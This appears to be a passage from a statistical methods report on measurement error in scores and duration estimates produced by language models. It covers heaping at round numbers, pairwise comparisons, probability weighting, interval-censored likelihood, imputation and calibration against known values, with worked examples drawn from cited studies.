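If one task's score is 1 higher than another's, the model should pick the higher-scoring task as the longer one 73% of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so the scale has no units, and the researcher needs some tasks of known length to convert it to hours. A set of 100 tasks has 4,950 pairs, but comparing a sample of them is enough.

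Asking a model to compare items directly can reveal differences that its clustered scores hide. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 values and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. Landesberg then asked it which response was better in each of 7,000 pairs, and ties among these pairs fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 of them, GPT-5 had given equal scores although the reference scores differed, and its direct choices for these were 78.5% accurate.

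Landesberg also found that selecting by scores achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over random selection, while selecting by comparisons achieved 61.2%. However, 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately bad raised both figures. Comparisons did not always help in choosing the best of four responses.

### Four methods tested on political texts

Licht and colleagues compared pairwise questions with plain scores, probability-weighted scores and *fine-tuning* (training a model further on examples of the task). They did this partly because of the heaping they found. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most campaign advertisements a 1 or an 8.

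The data were 334 survey answers about immigration, rated for fear; 935 advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections, rated for negativity; and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, rated for grandstanding. People had already compared thousands of pairs in each collection, and the reference was a Bradley-Terry scale fitted to their choices.

The table shows the rank correlation with that reference (1 is a perfect match), then the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 1 (lower is better). Both prompted methods used Qwen-2.5-72B with five worked examples. DeBERTa is a much smaller model.

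| Method | Immigration fear | Ad negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| Probability-weighted scores | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
| DeBERTa fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.22 |

Weighted scores ranked the texts at least as well as pairwise questions did, but were further from the reference values in two of the three collections. The better method therefore depends on whether the researcher needs the order of the texts or the distances between them. Weighting matters here, as Licht and colleagues report that pairwise questions produced better measurements than unweighted scores.

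Fine-tuning does the most to remove the cause of heaping. The fine-tuned model outputs a value directly instead of writing digits, so it can't default to commonly written numbers or copy a printed range. On grandstanding, 500 human-labelled pairs were enough for DeBERTa to match the ranking of the best prompted model. But a model trained on pairs produces scores without units, so estimating hours would again require tasks of known length.

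The human scale used as the reference was also imperfect. The researchers took 60 pairs on which Qwen's scores and the human scale disagreed strongly, and asked four people, two of whom had co-written the paper, to judge them without knowing which method had favoured which text. The majority sided with Qwen in 41 pairs and with the human scale in one. Some of the errors in the table may therefore come from the human scale.

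### Weighting by probability

If P(s) is the probability that the model gives to a permitted number s, the probability-weighted score is

score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)

The division is necessary because the model also gives some probability to words and other tokens that are not permitted scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains the advantage of the weighted score over the most probable score. Suppose a judge gives one essay a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the weighted scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

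Weighting cannot help much if a model gives nearly all its probability to one number. Without worked examples, Llama-3.3-70B ranked the campaign advertisements almost as well as Qwen-2.5-72B (0.89 against 0.91), but its error was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13). Licht and colleagues attribute the larger error to Llama's extreme confidence. Even after weighting, its scores clustered around 0, 0.9 and 1.

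The token probabilities can also share the bias of the written answers. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) asked seven models how much energy various portions of food contain. Doubling a portion's weight should double the estimate, but the models' estimates rose less than proportionally. The study measured this with the elasticity, roughly the percentage change in the estimate for a 1% change in weight. Elasticities calculated from the token probabilities differed from those of the written answers by at most 0.044. The models rarely split their probability between two answers, so weighting answers by probability changed little.

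Decimals are harder to handle because they can take several tokens. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that the probability of the first token is then a poor guide to the probability of the whole number. In the band from 1 to 4 hours, a first token of "1" could be the start of 1, 1.25 or 1.5. The researcher has to calculate the probability of each complete number, or use a scale on which every score is one token. Licht and colleagues chose 1 to 9 for this reason.

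### Averaging repeated answers

Sampling many answers and averaging them approximates the probability-weighted score without access to the probabilities. It reduces random variation but leaves any error that the answers share. If a model's answers for an item are wrong by b on average and vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average of k independent answers is

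b² + σ²/k

Suppose the answers for a task are 0.75 hours too low on average and have a standard deviation of 0.5 hours. The typical error is 0.90 hours for one answer and 0.77 hours for the average of ten, and it never falls below 0.75 hours however many answers are averaged. Adding more items does not remove the bias either. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) makes the same point about model-labelled texts, where a systematic difference from expert labels remains as the number of texts grows.

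A model can give the same score repeatedly and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B repeated its own scores exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3% of the time, but LLaMA's scores agreed less with human ratings than Qwen's did.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same problem in a larger study whose hypotheses and main analyses were fixed before data collection. Twelve models each graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine models needed one call to reach the study's standard for repeatable scores, and the other three needed two. Yet the twelve models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. More calls would have made those averages more precise without moving them closer to the human scores.

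Averaging answers can reduce bias if they come from prompts with different biases, such as prompts with different cutpoints. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* offers some evidence for varying the wording. For one set of whole-number prompts, ten Gemma3 scores from a single wording had an average correlation of 0.348 with the human scores, while ten scores from a mixture of equivalent wordings reached 0.373. For Llama 4 Scout, the average of all 58 prompts reached 0.446, against 0.403 for the best single prompt, but this comparison is less fair because it sets 58 answers against one.

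Correlations show only that the order of the articles improved. In more than 1.6 million requests, Gemma3 never gave an article the lowest score of 1, although the human expert had given that score to about 1% of them. In a hypothetical example from the study, four articles deserve scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a model's average scores for them are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. The order is perfect, but the gaps are a fifth of their proper size.

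### Keeping the band and discarding the number

When a researcher cannot run the model again, the most cautious option is to ignore the numbers it gave and use only the bands. The bands are enough to calculate the share of items above a cutpoint, but they give only upper and lower limits for an average. The invented table at the start of this report had 24 tasks under 1 hour, 60 at 1 to 4 hours and 16 at 4 to 8 hours. The average would be 1.24 hours if every task were at the bottom of its band and 3.92 hours if every task were at the top.

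To narrow that range, the researcher has to assume something about how the true values are spread. An *interval-censored likelihood* does this without assigning a value to each task. The researcher chooses a family of curves for the true durations and looks for the member of the family that makes the observed bands most probable. If F(x) is the share of tasks that take at most x hours under a given curve, and task i is in the band from aᵢ to bᵢ, the likelihood is

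L = ∏ [F(bᵢ) − F(aᵢ)]

where ∏ means multiplying over all tasks. In the example, a task of more than 8 hours could only have gone in the top band, so it makes sense to treat that band as "more than 4 hours". The logarithm of the likelihood is then

ln L = 24 ln F(1) + 60 ln[F(4) − F(1)] + 16 ln[1 − F(4)]

Suppose the durations are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This curve has two adjustable values, enough to match the shares of 24%, 60% and 16% exactly, and an exact match gives the highest possible likelihood. In a normal distribution, 24% of values lie more than 0.706 standard deviations below the mean, and 84% lie below a point 0.994 above it. Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 4 is 1.386,

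(0 − μ)/σ = −0.706 and (1.386 − μ)/σ = 0.994

The solution is σ = 0.815 and μ = 0.576. The median duration is e^μ, or 1.78 hours, and the average is e^(μ + σ²/2), or 2.48 hours.

The model's own numbers average 2.14 hours, but the clusters at 1 and 4 hours explain little of the difference between this average and the fitted curve's. In the middle band, the numbers average 2.04 hours and the curve 2.10, because the answers at the band's two edges nearly cancel out. Most of the difference comes from the top band, where the numbers average 5.0 hours and the curve 6.6.

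The method also relies most on its assumptions in the top band. Another common curve, the Weibull, matches the same three shares exactly but gives an overall average of 2.35 hours. The data cannot show which curve is right. More bands at the long end would help, as would a few timed tasks.

Putting tasks in the wrong band causes a much larger error. If 10 of the 60 tasks in the middle band really took more than 4 hours, the same log-normal calculation with the correct shares would give an average of 3.50 hours instead of 2.48. The error would not be visible in the fit, because the curve matches the wrong shares just as well as the correct ones.

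#### Using some of the numbers

A researcher could treat answers that look precise as narrow ranges and only the answers at band edges as wide ones. For example, 2.5 hours would become 2.25 to 2.75, while an answer at an edge could mean anywhere from 1 to 4. Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, set out when this is valid. Their main condition is that the data are *coarsened at random*, meaning that the chance of getting a particular vague answer must be the same for every true value it could represent.

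Bands meet this condition if the model always picks the correct one, since every task from 1 to 4 hours then gets the same label. Edge answers may violate it, for example if a model answers "1" or "4" for tasks within half an hour of an edge and gives the true duration for the rest. The likelihood would then treat the edge answers as spread like the others, place most of them near the middle of the band, and underestimate the variation in durations. Using only the band that each answer falls in avoids this error but discards some information.

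### Filling in values inside the bands

When an analysis needs a number for every item, *multiple imputation* supplies one by drawing a plausible true value from a fitted distribution. The researcher does this several times, analyses each completed data set, and averages the results. The differences between the results show how much uncertainty comes from not knowing the true values.

Heitjan and Rubin (1990), in *Inference from coarse data via multiple imputation with application to age heaping*, used multiple imputation on the ages of Tanzanian children, which clustered at whole and half years. They tried a simple model and a more complex one that also used each child's sex and body measurements, and found that the two could lead to very similar conclusions.

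The results depended much more heavily on whether the heaping arose because all ages were rounded to the nearest year or because some were cut down to completed years. A child recorded as 2 would be between 1½ and 2½ if the age was rounded, but between 2 and 3 if it was cut down, which is half a year older on average. It was impossible to tell from the data which had happened.

Answers from language models raise the same difficulty. In the invented table, 27 tasks in the middle band have an answer of 1 hour. If that answer means "between 1 and 1½ hours", the tasks average about 1.25 hours. If it means "somewhere in this band", they average about 2.10 hours under the fitted curve. The choice changes the total for the 100 tasks by about 23 hours, more than a tenth of the 214 hours that the model reported. The moved-cutpoint test can help because it shows how many of the answers at 1 depend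 on the band.

Imputation also cannot create information about individual items. A researcher who later wants to know whether better-paid work takes longer has to include pay in the imputation. Otherwise the drawn values will show no relationship with pay inside a band, even if one exists.

### Calibrating to known values

*Calibration* is the only one of these adjustments that can correct for the model choosing the wrong band. The researcher obtains true values for a random sample of items, measures the model's errors on them, and uses those errors to correct its estimates for the rest.

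For an average, the calculation is short. Suppose a model's estimates average 1.75 hours over 1,000 tasks. The researcher times 50 of these tasks, chosen at random, and finds a true average of 2.60 hours where the model's estimates averaged 1.80. The corrected average is

2.60 + (1.75 − 1.80) = 2.55 hours

If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 hour, the standard error of this result is about 1/√50, or 0.14 hours. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a more general version that multiplies the difference in brackets by a factor chosen to reduce the uncertainty.

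Shares need a different formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

corrected share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The share of items truly above a cutpoint can be estimated as (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), where p is the share of items that the model places above the cutpoint, q₁ is the proportion of items truly above it that the model places above, and q₀ is the proportion of items truly below it that the model places below. If p is 30%, q₁ is 70% and q₀ is 95%, the corrected share is 38.5%. The formula becomes unstable when the model barely distinguishes the two groups, because q₀ + q₁ is then close to 1. If q₀ + q₁ is 1.1, an error of one percentage point in p changes the corrected share by ten percentage points.

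#### How many known values are enough

Sunkavalli tested calibration on the Brazilian essays in an analysis added after the planned ones. Before calibration, the models' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. Subtracting each model's average error reduced it to 167 points when the average came from 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A straight-line adjustment based on 100 essays reduced the error to 154. Matching the whole distribution of model scores to the human one reduced it only to 178, because this more flexible method fitted chance features of the sample.

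Calibrating on 30 essays gave 29 of the 37 points of improvement that the best method gave with 100. Most of the error still remained, because the models' scores also differed from the human scores on individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, the most severe of the cheaper models wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibration reduced that to 10% but raised the share of wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so the model still misjudged about a quarter of the essays.

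Applying the same correction to every answer can also make some answers worse. On two of four sets of English essays, every model was harsher on good essays than on weak ones, and adding the same number of points to every score cannot remove that difference.

The baseball surveys show the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues had OpenAI's models read fans' comments and predict the 0-to-10 ratings those fans had given. The best version's predictions were 0.83 points too low on average. Adding 0.83 to every prediction would correct the average but worsen the predictions for fans who gave a 0, since those predictions can't be too low.

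Correction can't fix some errors because the text lacks the necessary information. Hong and colleagues rewrote their prompt to stop GPT-4.1 from giving too much weight to minor complaints. The share of predictions within one point of the fan's rating rose from 67% to 69%, and it was 67% for the newer GPT-5.2 with the same prompt. When the best version missed by two points or more, its prediction was too low 86% of the time. One fan described an exciting win and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor, and gave a rating of 8. The model predicted 4, but nothing in the comment showed how little the encounter had mattered. Estimates of how many hours a task takes are limited in the same way when the task description omits the size of a spreadsheet.

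### When bands are good enough

Researchers can defend two-step data by arguing that models choose bands more reliably than free numbers, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Gemma3 scored the same articles twice with the same prompt, 3.1% of its scores changed when it was limited to whole numbers and 29.3% changed when it could use any value in between. But a coarse scale hides small changes, and the finer scores ranked the articles slightly better.

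Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed on each. Agreement between the average human and average model ratings, measured with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Agreement was lowest on the middle scale, so coarser scales were not consistently better. The raters gave free scores rather than choosing between described categories, so the test is only indirect evidence about bands.

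The argument for asking the model for a band instead of a number is strongest when the bands are clearly described, people have checked a sample of the model's choices, and the reported result is the share of items in each band. The number within the band is then unnecessary, and so is correcting it.

#### Rankings

Clustering also matters less when only the order of the items counts. Llama-3.3-70B ranked campaign advertisements well despite its clustered scores, because the advertisements differed widely. Clustering is still a problem when a researcher has to choose between similar items. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 across all responses but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Responses tied for the top score in 99% of cases, so the final choice was largely random. Similarly, a two-step question could sort tasks into short and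 long but be no help in finding the longest task in a band.

#### Changes over time

In two-step data, an error cancels out when two periods are compared only if the prompt, bands and model stay the same and the items are spread over enough bands that they do not cross a cutpoint together.

Model updates can easily make scores from before and after the update incomparable. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in all five. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores on the same essays by 133 points, so a school that switched would have seen a large drop in scores even if its students wrote as well as before. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false decline to almost zero on average.

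Re-scoring a fixed set of items with both versions is an easier check because it needs no human scores. With 20 essays, it would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

Compressed estimates understate real change even when the same model makes all of them. If a model's estimates rise by only half an hour for each extra hour of true duration, a 2-hour increase in task length will appear as a 1-hour increase. The direction of the trend would be right, but its size would need to be calibrated against tasks of known length.
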